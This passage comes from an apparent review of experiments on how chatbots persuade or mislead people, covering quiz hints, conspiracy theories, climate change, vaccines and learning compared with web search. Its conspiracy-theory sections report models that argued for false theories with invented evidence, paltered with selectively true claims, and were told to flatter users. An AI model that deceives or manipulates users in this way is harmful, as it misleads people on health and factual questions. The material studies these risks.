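Some students in the third experiment saw only a static hint, in which "the LLM Assistant" stated the supposedly correct answer without reasons. Overall, 17% of them gave up their correct answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. So reasons and discussion more than doubled the share of students who gave up a correct answer. Explanations had also increased the harm for headlines.

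Feedback also affected trust in hints. With feedback, 25% of students followed a hint that had always been right to a wrong final answer, and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people may learn to trust a chatbot much as they learn to trust any signal that keeps turning out right, without forming any special relationship through conversation.

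In the fourth experiment, 263 adults took advice either from GPT-5 or from another participant, and everyone got feedback. Across all five conversations, people chose the adviser's assigned answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human. A record of being right every time raised GPT-5's success rate in the last conversation from 55% to 90%. For human advisers, the rate rose only from 45% to 51%, which could be chance. One possible reason is that the human advisers often didn't understand the answers they had to defend, and people may get less credit for a right answer when they give bad reasons for it. Even when arguing for the truth, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

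The comparison shows little about human experts, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who knew no more physics than the people they advised. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI correctly guessed that it was an AI.

### When the truth had an advantage

To test whether the AI was more persuasive when arguing for the truth, Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which it disagreed with the participant and the side it argued was unrelated to its record. The AI succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. In their statistical model, this advantage grew with participants' initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%.

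Nearly all of this came from people who were already right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's predicted success in misleading them fell from 82% to 60%. Confidence made less difference among people who were wrong, and the AI could still correct 77% of those who were 90% confident. This is encouraging because it suggests that confident people resist more when they are right than when they are wrong. This advantage did not appear with static hints, so it seems to depend on people being able to question the claim.

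The combined result falls just short of statistical significance if the conversations in which the AI gave up are left out, though the link with confidence remains. The AI might also argue better for the answer it would have given unprompted, which on these questions was usually the truth. If so, the advantage of arguing for the truth could disappear on questions where the model's default answer is wrong. Human advisers offer some evidence against this explanation, since they did better with the truth even when they had first got the question wrong. Their truth advantage in the last conversation was also larger than GPT-5's (65% against 33% for humans, 78% against 63% for GPT-5), perhaps because better persuaders depend less on being right.

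Confidence also offers limited protection against persuasion. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability did not resist persuasion better, although few claimed advanced knowledge. People who said they enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted somewhat better.

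### From puzzles to expert questions

Two of the conditions that made people easiest to mislead apply to the gardener. She is only 55% confident, barely better than a coin toss, and nobody will tell her whether the chatbot was right. In the second experiment, which comes closest to her situation, the AI changed about nine answers in ten, whether the AI had been right or wrong before and whether or not it was now telling the truth.

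That figure is probably too high for a question about cancer. The students had no money or health at stake and no particular reason to care about the answers. They also answered straight after the conversation, so we don't know how many would have changed back later. Jones and colleagues had picked the questions each person was least sure about. When Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers, the AI changed far fewer answers, though the questions were also easier. Someone worried about her health might ask the AI harder questions or consult a second source, which both experiments forbade.

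Puzzles also differ from expert questions in how people can check the answers. The sourdough question contains everything needed to answer it, and a patient student can work out the canoe question with a pencil. The gardener can't work out how many mice developed tumours just by thinking. If the truth advantage comes from people testing arguments against what they already know, it should be smaller for her. Participants in the study by Costello and colleagues also started out unsure about the conspiracy theories, and the AI was about equally persuasive when arguing for and against them.

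Most of these advisers were also instructed to argue for an assigned answer, unlike ordinary chatbots. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots mislead people. They do suggest that, on questions without feedback, users mostly wouldn't notice if a chatbot began to mislead them.

Participants in these experiments got either immediate, authoritative feedback or none. The gardener might get something in between, such as a health agency's page that contradicts the chatbot, or a friend whose plants died after she followed its advice. Jones and colleagues leave open whether such weaker signals would be enough. The gardener would learn something about the chatbot's gardening advice from a dead plant, but she would still have to guess whether to trust the chatbot on cancer.

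## Experiments on conspiracy theories, climate change and vaccines

Quiz takers have little reason to cling to a wrong answer, but people who believe a conspiracy theory may have defended it for years. Psychologists have often explained such beliefs by the needs they meet, such as a wish for certainty or control. If those needs were the whole explanation, facts would hardly matter. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. People can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may not address the reasons a particular person has.

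### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

The 2,190 participants, all Americans, each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, read this description and argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the AI about a neutral topic. The arguments reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chats in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another. In both, belief fell by about 20% from its starting level.

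The effect was about the same size two months later. By contrast, more than half of the AI's effect on British policy opinions disappeared within a month. People may remember an answer to their own doubts better than a dozen facts about housing, but the two projects differed in too many ways to tell.

A fact-check of a sample of the AI's statements found that 99% were true, according to the Science Media Centre, a New Zealand service for journalists. But the AI always argued against the theories, so these experiments can't show whether participants moved toward the truth or toward whatever the AI said.

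The average also doesn't show how much some participants resisted. People who called their theory extremely important to their worldview moved by only 5.8 points. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, describe transcripts in which participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who complained that it took anything it was told as the truth.

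Participants knew they were talking to an AI and may have trusted it as a neutral machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling some of 955 people that their partner was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. In two-round conversations, described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, GPT-4o lowered confidence in both groups, with no significant difference between them. *Artificial Influence* reports a similar experiment with 1,690 people, in which ChatGPT was presented as an expert, another survey respondent or itself. It reduced certainty under every label. The expert label worked better than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label did not. The two results are compatible if the expert label helps a little and the AI label falls between the other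 two.

An AI can rebut old theories with decades of published research, but it has much less evidence to draw on just after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump (472 people) and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Both times, talking with the AI lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with a neutral chat. A static list of the known facts lowered it by only about 1 point.

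The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI used fewer facts and more questions, and more often pointed out that missing information is not evidence of a plot. People can check that reasoning themselves, so it is a better reason to change their minds than a fact they have to take on trust. But the same reasoning would also lower belief in a theory that later turned out to be true.

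### The same method in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues had the AI argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. Across four experiments, 3,996 participants each chose a theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

The nearly equal shifts of 13.6 points up and 12.1 down came from a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. With its ordinary safeguards, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to, so the safeguards made hardly any difference. The instructions in both experiments allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence.

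The average changes were similar, but large changes were much more common when the AI argued against a theory. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. This may mean that the truth has an advantage in producing large changes of mind. Part of the difference could also come from the scale, because someone who starts at 55 has to reach 95 to rise by 40 points but only has to drop to 15 to fall by 40.

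People also liked the misleading AI better. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory, and found it more informative and less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose more. The misleading AI had an easier task because it supported an idea that people already found partly credible and could invent evidence that was new to them. However, an analysis that pools all four experiments reports higher ratings for the AI that argued against the theories, which conflicts with the paper's abstract. The pattern may have reversed with the newest models, or the sentence reporting the pooled result may contain a mistake.

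Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and had another copy of GPT-4o rebut the false claims. One person initially gave a 49% chance that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour. Their estimate rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with made-up evidence, and fell to 10% after the correction. On average, participants' belief ended up 5.8 points lower than it started in the experiment without safeguards, and 3.2 points lower in the one with ordinary safeguards.

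False beliefs from a chatbot can therefore be reversed, at least when the correction comes within minutes and from a corrector that has read the whole conversation. The gardener would have neither a warning nor such a corrector. The results might also mean that people follow whichever AI they talked to last. In the experiment with newer models, however, people whom the AI had talked out of a theory then had a second conversation to correct any false claims, and their belief in the theory did not return. This counts somewhat against that explanation, though the second AI was not arguing for the theory.

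### Telling the AI to be accurate

Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate information, an instruction called a truth constraint, and no longer allowed it to invent evidence. It was still about as good at arguing against conspiracy theories, but its effect when arguing for them fell by roughly two-thirds.

| GPT-4o's set-up | Arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing for it | Arguing against the theory | False claims when arguing against it |
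|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, may invent evidence | +13.6 points | 26.5% | −12.1 points | 11.8% |
| Ordinary safeguards, may invent evidence | +11.9 points | 22.8% | −12.9 points | 4.5% |
| Ordinary safeguards, truth constraint | +4.6 points | 5.9% | −11.0 points | 4.0% |

The constraint reduced GPT-4o's effect in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which it had to promote the theory, it did not really argue for it. It often set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the remaining 85%, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect it had without the constraint. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that each change accounts for about half of the total reduction.

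A truth constraint could make an AI persuader useful even if it chose its side at random. Suppose everyone starts with a 55% belief in a false theory and moves by the average amount. If the AI argues for each side half the time, the average squared error rises from 0.3025 to 0.327 without safeguards and to 0.312 with ordinary ones, but falls to 0.274 with the truth constraint. The constraint clearly helps, though all three results would probably be higher in practice because real people differ in how far they move.

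The instruction can only help to the extent that the model has accurate information. GPT-4o's training data included many rebuttals of the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. It might include much less about a new weedkiller, so the model could follow the instruction and still mislead the gardener. An operator who wants to mislead her can also leave the instruction out.

### True claims and a false conclusion

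Costello and colleagues distinguish an argument's local truth (whether each of its claims is true) from its global truth (whether its conclusion is true). Under the truth constraint, the fact-checker rated only about 6% of the claims supporting the theories as false, although around nine in ten of the theories were false.

This could happen with chemtrails. Aircraft leave white trails that can last for hours, the US military secretly seeded clouds over Vietnam to make it rain, and governments have carried out harmful experiments on their own citizens and lied about it. Someone who hears only these true statements might well start to wonder about the trails. As in the models of selective evidence, she is misled by the information left out.

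Costello and colleagues conclude that the constrained AI appeared to palter, which means to mislead with true statements. They also looked at the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims. For the ordinary GPT-4o without the constraint, these conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average of 11.9.

But the evidence for paltering is indirect. Each constrained conversation contained about twelve checkable claims that bore on the theory. If 5.9% of the claims were false, and the false ones were spread at random, about half of the conversations would still have contained at least one, which might account for much of the persuasion. The 5.9% also leaves out half-truths, because a claim counted as false only if the fact-checker rated it below 40 out of 100. A more direct test would use only true claims and give some people a one-sided selection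 and others a fair one.

### Four newer models

The last of the four experiments used models from four companies. The models kept their default safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which they had to argue for the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
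| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions, arguing against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refusing in another 15.6%. The other three models complied and were more persuasive than GPT-4o had been, though they also wrote about twice as much. Among these three, the model that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect, and the one that made the most had the smallest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier finding that extra lies don't add much persuasion.

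Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking is weak evidence of which company's chatbot is safest now. The results still show that developers can build a capable model that resists such instructions, and that three of the four companies had not done so.

Costello and colleagues also asked the 1,272 people in this experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. On this measure, the AI did have a larger effect when it argued against a theory than when it argued for one. After it argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After it argued for a theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and either increase could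 be due to chance.

The gap was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved toward the AI's side, so it seems to come more from caution about what they say in public than from an ability to spot false arguments. People know that others may laugh at a conspiracy theory, but others are unlikely to laugh at the gardener for posting that her weedkiller causes cancer. If a chatbot has misled her, the same caution may not stop her from passing the claim on to her neighbours. The posts were also only an exercise, and nobody published them.

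### Climate change

The scientific consensus on climate change is well established, so moving someone toward it makes their beliefs more accurate. But many people's doubts are only partly about the science. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, asked people for their main reservation. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed (10%) and worry about the economic cost of climate policies (8%). The 1,947 people with reservations then talked to an AI about them, talked about something else, or read a statement about the scientific consensus.

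Only the AI weakened people's reservations; a statement that scientists agree about climate change did not. The AI also did more than the statement to increase donations to a climate charity and willingness to make sacrifices. Between 35% and 40% of the AI's effect remained a month later. However, the comparison favoured the AI, because telling people that scientists agree doesn't help those who already accept the science and feel overwhelmed by it.

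Other experiments found weaker effects. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* (Hornsey and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 949 and 333 people. Conversations with ChatGPT made climate sceptics slightly less confident in their views, but the effects on scepticism were inconsistent and did not last. Six rounds of conversation worked no better than three. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind* reports that in the experiment with 1,690 people and three labels, ChatGPT reduced certainty in every kind of false belief tested except those about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, the two most like the gardener's question.

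How credible people find a chatbot may have little to do with its accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate and then rate how credible its answers were. The ratings depended mostly on the reader, and were higher among people who already accepted the scientific consensus, were younger or knew ChatGPT well. Low ratings don't always prevent persuasion, though. In older research described by the Wisconsin Energy Institute, climate sceptics were disappointed by their conversation with a chatbot but ended up closer to the scientific consensus.

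### Vaccines and genetically modified food

Vaccine researchers have tested chatbots against good leaflets, which is a harder comparison. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents who said their children had not been vaccinated against HPV or were unsure whether they had. HPV is a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. Some parents spent at least three minutes talking with GPT-4o, which had been given their main reason for not vaccinating. Others spent at least three minutes reading a text of about 600 words from their government's health service.

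The leaflet did as well as the chatbot. It raised the stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.53 standard deviations relative to parents who got no message, compared with 0.48 for the chatbot in its usual style and 0.33 for a chatbot that kept its messages short. After 45 days, only the leaflet still had a detectable effect (0.17). None of the three increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. The usual chatbot wrote about 820 words, more than the leaflet, but the extra text and personalization gave it no advantage. More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, which makes the comparison less certain.

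Xu and colleagues, in *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, got a similar result with 7,368 Americans in October 2025. GPT-4 Turbo raised the intention to vaccinate by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters, while a leaflet from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention raised it by 8.0 and 5.5. These differences could be due to chance, though the AI more often produced increases of over 30 points. In a fact-check of all 15,559 of the AI's claims, only 0.4% were judged medically inaccurate. Sehgal and colleagues mention an American trial in which a chatbot outperformed such a leaflet, but the parents had spent much longer with the chatbot.

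*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in China in which the parents of girls in 90 school classes had access to a chatbot about the vaccine for two weeks, while parents in 90 other classes got only the usual local health promotion. The average score on a six-point knowledge test rose from 3.9 to 4.3 among parents with the chatbot and from 3.7 to 3.8 among the others. Parents with the chatbot also got slightly better at identifying rumours.

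These gains are small, about two extra correct answers for every five parents. Yet 7.1% of the parents with the chatbot booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% of the others, and 49% consulted a health professional about it, compared with 18%. Their stated willingness to vaccinate did not rise. Perhaps the chatbot mainly helped already willing parents find out what to do next. A study that used intention as a stand-in for knowledge would have missed the gain in knowledge.

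Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) compared a simple chatbot with plain text about genetically modified food in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, a study that predates today's chatbots. Some participants chose which arguments and rebuttals to read in the chatbot, while others saw the whole list at once. Both groups became much more positive about such food, and the chatbot was no more persuasive than the list. A single statement that scientists consider the food safe had a smaller effect.

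Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had 813 people in China discuss their concerns about genetically modified food with DeepSeek-V3. Their average attitude towards the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Personalising the AI's answers increased the rise slightly, but only when the AI was given both a person's background and the risks that worried them. The study had no control group that skipped the conversation, so part of the rise could come from answering the same questions twice. The scale also averages answers to the expert question of whether such food is safe with answers to the non-expert question of whether it is ethically acceptable.

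### Whether these dialogues inform people

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Did the chatbot beat a plain text? |
|---|---|---|
| Czarnek and colleagues, climate | Beliefs, attitudes and donations | Yes, a statement of the consensus |
| Hornsey and colleagues, climate | Beliefs, intentions and policy support | Compared shorter and longer chats |
| Wang, climate | Credibility ratings | Compared readers and answers |
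| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV | Intention and reported vaccination | No, and the text's effect lasted longer |
| Xu and colleagues, HPV | Intention | No significant difference |
| Hou and colleagues, HPV | Knowledge, willingness and vaccination | Compared with usual health promotion |
| Altay and colleagues, modified food | Attitudes | No |
| Xi and colleagues, modified food | Attitudes and willingness to eat it | Compared kinds of personalisation |

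The chatbot's advantage over written text seems to depend on what the text leaves out. The chatbot was more persuasive than a bare statement about the climate consensus and a list of facts about a shooting, neither of which dealt with each reader's own doubts. It was not more persuasive than leaflets that answered parents' common questions, or a list that already contained the rebuttals. This supports the idea that the content persuades people, and that conversation mainly helps to find the right content for each person.

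A hopeful interpretation is that the dialogues inform people. When an AI argues for the scientific consensus, nearly everything it says is true, and people change their minds after hearing facts relevant to their doubts. Most of the experiments did not test whether participants learned those facts, but Hou and colleagues found that parents learned a little.

People responded in much the same way when Costello and colleagues reversed the instructions. Those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether the chatbot was correcting them or misleading them. Participants who gave up a false theory may have been shown true statements, but they could not have distinguished these from the invented ones shown to other participants. They ended up better informed because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for the correct side.

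These views conflict less than they seem to. A dialogue can pass on accurate information even if the reader would have accepted false information just as easily. Whether she is justified in believing it depends on how often the system argues for the truth and on whether false claims are harder for it to defend than true ones. The truth constraint and GPT-5.2 show that developers can improve both, but the reader cannot tell whether they have.

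A parent can judge a leaflet from a public health agency somewhat more easily than a chatbot's answer. She knows who wrote the leaflet, and that other parents and their doctors can read the same words and object if they are wrong, whereas nobody else sees what the chatbot told her.

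## Experiments that measure knowledge, understanding and confidence

A parent who plans to vaccinate her child after talking to a chatbot may have learned how the vaccine works, or she may have taken the chatbot's word for it. Asking about her plans won't show which, so some researchers have tested what people know after using a chatbot and how sure they are of it.

### Four kinds of test

Suppose a chatbot has convinced the gardener that her weedkiller is safe, mainly by pointing out that the mice that developed tumours had received thousands of times a gardener's dose. Researchers could test her in four ways.

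| Test | Example | Could she pass without understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual quiz | Did the mice receive more than a gardener would? | Yes, if she remembers what the chatbot wrote |
| Explaining in her own words | Why don't the mouse studies show that gardeners are at risk? | Often, by paraphrasing the chatbot |
| Applying the idea to a new case | What if a new study found tumours at ordinary doses? | Rarely, unless the chatbot had covered that case |
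| Comparing confidence with score | How sure is she of each quiz answer? | Yes, by admitting that she is guessing |

Quizzes are easy to run and mark, but they cover only what their writers thought to ask. The reader misled by four real studies could get full marks in a quiz about them and still be wrong about the weedkiller. Questions about a new case are harder to answer from memory. A study that found tumours at ordinary doses should worry the gardener if she understands why the dose matters, but she will dismiss it if she has only learned that mouse studies don't count.

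The last test measures whether she knows how much she knows. Say she gets five out of ten questions right before the conversation, with an average confidence of 55%, and six right afterwards, with an average confidence of 80%. She has learned something, but her overconfidence has grown from 5 percentage points to 20. A study would need to measure both her score and her confidence to detect both changes.

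People's own sense of understanding can't replace these tests. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for simple facts such as the capitals of countries, perhaps because people find out at once whether they can recall a capital. The gardener should likewise be better at judging whether she remembers the dose than whether she understands why it matters.

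### Learning facts from a chatbot

The best evidence that people learn from chatbots comes from comparisons with search engines. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK residents how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant then used either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or internet search to research two of these topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

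Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap in belief between true and false statements grew by 0.26 log-odds units more on researched topics than on the others. The average gap of 0.67 units corresponded to about one point on the seven-point scale, so the gain from research was very roughly 0.4 points. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for the other group.

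The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 units, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they treat the fact that their interval contains this whole range as evidence of equivalence. Equivalence normally requires the interval to fit inside the negligible range. Their data are consistent with a difference half as large as the gain from research, so "as effectively as" in the title is a little too strong.

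Some of the answers the researchers counted as correct are also doubtful. They marked as true the statement that renewables provide 50% of the UK's energy, but that is roughly the figure for electricity and far too high for energy as a whole. They marked as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates, although some scientists have claimed this. Anyone who researched these statements well would have lost marks. This matters less for the comparison with search, since both groups rated the same kinds of statements.

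Research also moved people's opinions somewhat toward progressive views, by about the same amount in both groups. When people change their opinions after using a chatbot, the chatbot is therefore not always the cause, since they may react to the same facts in the same way wherever they find them.

Other comparisons also favour chatbots slightly or show no difference. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative experiments in the United States, on crime rates and on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google. They were about as confident in what they had learned as the Google users, and understood the material better.

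Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that could draw on the official guide to the November 2024 referendums, while others used an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved answers to in-depth questions and reduced overconfidence. But participants used the chatbot or the guide to answer the questions, so the chatbot may have helped them find information rather than remember it.

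Students have more reason to remember what they read, and the results for them vary widely. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 trials in which 955 students either used language models as personalised learning aids or were in a control group. The models raised knowledge scores by 0.53 standard deviations on average, but the certainty of this evidence is very low. A similar new trial could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.81 standard deviations to a gain of 1.88. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported feeling more engaged but did worse in a test than those who studied in traditional ways.

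### Explanations that raise confidence

*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) measured knowledge and confidence separately in the same people. In the United States and India, 152 participants had 397 conversations with a chatbot about political parties' records on issues such as air quality, crime and unemployment. Before and after, they answered multiple-choice questions and rated how confident they were in their understanding of the issue. The chatbot, which used Llama 3.1, acted as a tutor. Its instructions included news articles and the quiz questions, but it was not supposed to give away the answers.

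Participants' confidence rose more when explanations made up a larger share of what the chatbot wrote, but their knowledge did not. The association between explanations and knowledge was slightly negative, which could be due to chance.

Furniturewala and colleagues conclude that explanations contribute to learning by affecting how much people engage with the material. They measured engagement by counting the words suggesting reasoning or doubt that participants used in their messages. But the indirect effect they report is negative, which would mean that more explanation went with less learning by this route. Longer conversations went with larger knowledge gains mainly among participants who wrote reflectively or felt able to understand politics, and such people may learn more from any source.

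These are only associations, because the researchers did not randomly vary how much the chatbot explained, and every participant had a chatbot. The quiz was also a poor test of understanding. One question asked which topic experts expected to matter to voters in 2024, and participants could give the answer, climate change, by remembering an article.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans a model's answers to exam and trivia questions, varied the accompanying explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

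Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

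In another set of experiments, each answer came with a long explanation of around 100 words, a short one of around 30, or just a statement such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it (they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with just the statement). Similarly, people who discussed policy with an AI felt they had learned more when it made more claims, even false ones.

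People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, but this result is less informative because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, and people used to better answers would expect higher accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, since participants saw the same questions with explanations of different lengths.

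Matching a model's wording to its internal probability partly helps. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability, people judged the model's answers more accurately. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They usually chose the model's answer, and when they chose a different one they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is unreliable doesn't give people a better one, though they can at least ask someone else.

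### Reading a summary or finding the sources

People who use a search engine have to choose which results to open and combine the information themselves. Melumad and Yun (2025) suspected that this work deepens learning. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. In one, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. People who had used ChatGPT spent less time learning, put less thought into their advice, and wrote shorter texts that were more alike.

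The second experiment tested whether the differences arose only because Google had led people to more varied information. In it, 1,979 people saw the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, and the pattern was similar. Hedrih also reports that the differences appeared even when the summaries included web links, so a link to the health agency's page may not be enough for the gardener to learn as much as she would by searching.

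Asking people to write advice tests whether they can explain something in their own words, but length and originality are imperfect measures of knowledge. Ten people who have read the same good summary may all give the same short, correct advice about when to plant beans. New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025) reports that chatbot users also mentioned fewer concrete facts, which is somewhat better evidence. They may have known fewer facts or made less effort to write them down. Participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was.

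These experiments are also poor evidence that chatbots create an illusion of understanding. People who read AI summaries felt they had learned less than the other participants did, even when the facts were the same. If they really had learned less, they judged their own learning correctly.

### Using a chatbot to judge a medical case

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could apply a chatbot's knowledge to a particular case. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. 1,298 UK adults each read one or two scenarios, listed possible conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their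 own knowledge.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was less often than the control group. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but less often than the models did on their own.

Users left important details out of their first message to the model in 16 of 30 sampled conversations, and they added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, roughly twice as often as users then named one. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those users listed, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

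The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither person could have noticed the inconsistency from their own conversation.

Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The answer to the gardener's question also depends less on what she tells the chatbot, because her description doesn't change whether a chemical causes cancer. But if she asks whether she herself is in danger, the answer depends on how much and how often she sprays and whether she wears gloves, and she may not know that these details matter.

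### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Task | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Research a political topic | Belief in true and false statements | Similar gains with chatbots and search |
| Taylor and Richey | Research crime rates or vaccine safety | Learning, confidence and comprehension | Similar to search, with better comprehension |
| Ash and colleagues | Answer questions about referendums | Answers and overconfidence | Chatbot better than a voter guide |
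| Furniturewala and colleagues | Discuss politics with a tutor | Quiz score and confidence in one's understanding | More explanation went with more confidence only |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Judge a model's answers | Confidence in the model's answer | Longer explanations raised confidence only |
| Melumad and Yun | Learn about a topic and give advice | Effort, feeling of learning and quality of advice | Chatbot worse than search |
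| Bean and colleagues | Assess a medical case | Conditions named and action chosen | Chatbot worse than usual sources, or no better |

Chatbots did best when they could directly state the facts people needed and when people were then tested on those facts. They did worse when people had to produce something of their own, or had to supply half of the information and choose among several suggestions. A good quiz score after a conversation is therefore weak evidence that someone could use what they learned.

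"Confidence" also has several meanings in these experiments. Ash and colleagues measured whether people were too sure of themselves, Melumad and Yun asked how much people felt they had learned, and Steyvers and colleagues asked how much people trusted the AI's answer. These can differ in one person. The gardener might feel that she has learned little about toxicology and still be certain that the chatbot is right about her weedkiller. That combination is reasonable if the chatbot is reliable. It was less reasonable for participants who could barely tell the models' right answers from wrong ones.

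None of the experiments in the table used an AI that had been told to persuade people to take a side. A chatbot that is trying to inform people has no reason to leave out studies that count against a conclusion, so these results may not apply to AI persuaders.

### Testing knowledge after persuasion

A second trial by Luettgau and colleagues comes closer. In it, 1,711 people researched the same four topics with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version had its ordinary instructions. Another was told to flatter users and support what they already believed, and the third was told to persuade them of a randomly chosen set of views on each topic, using only accurate information and logical arguments. People gained about as much knowledge with the special instructions as without them (a difference of 0.03 units, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

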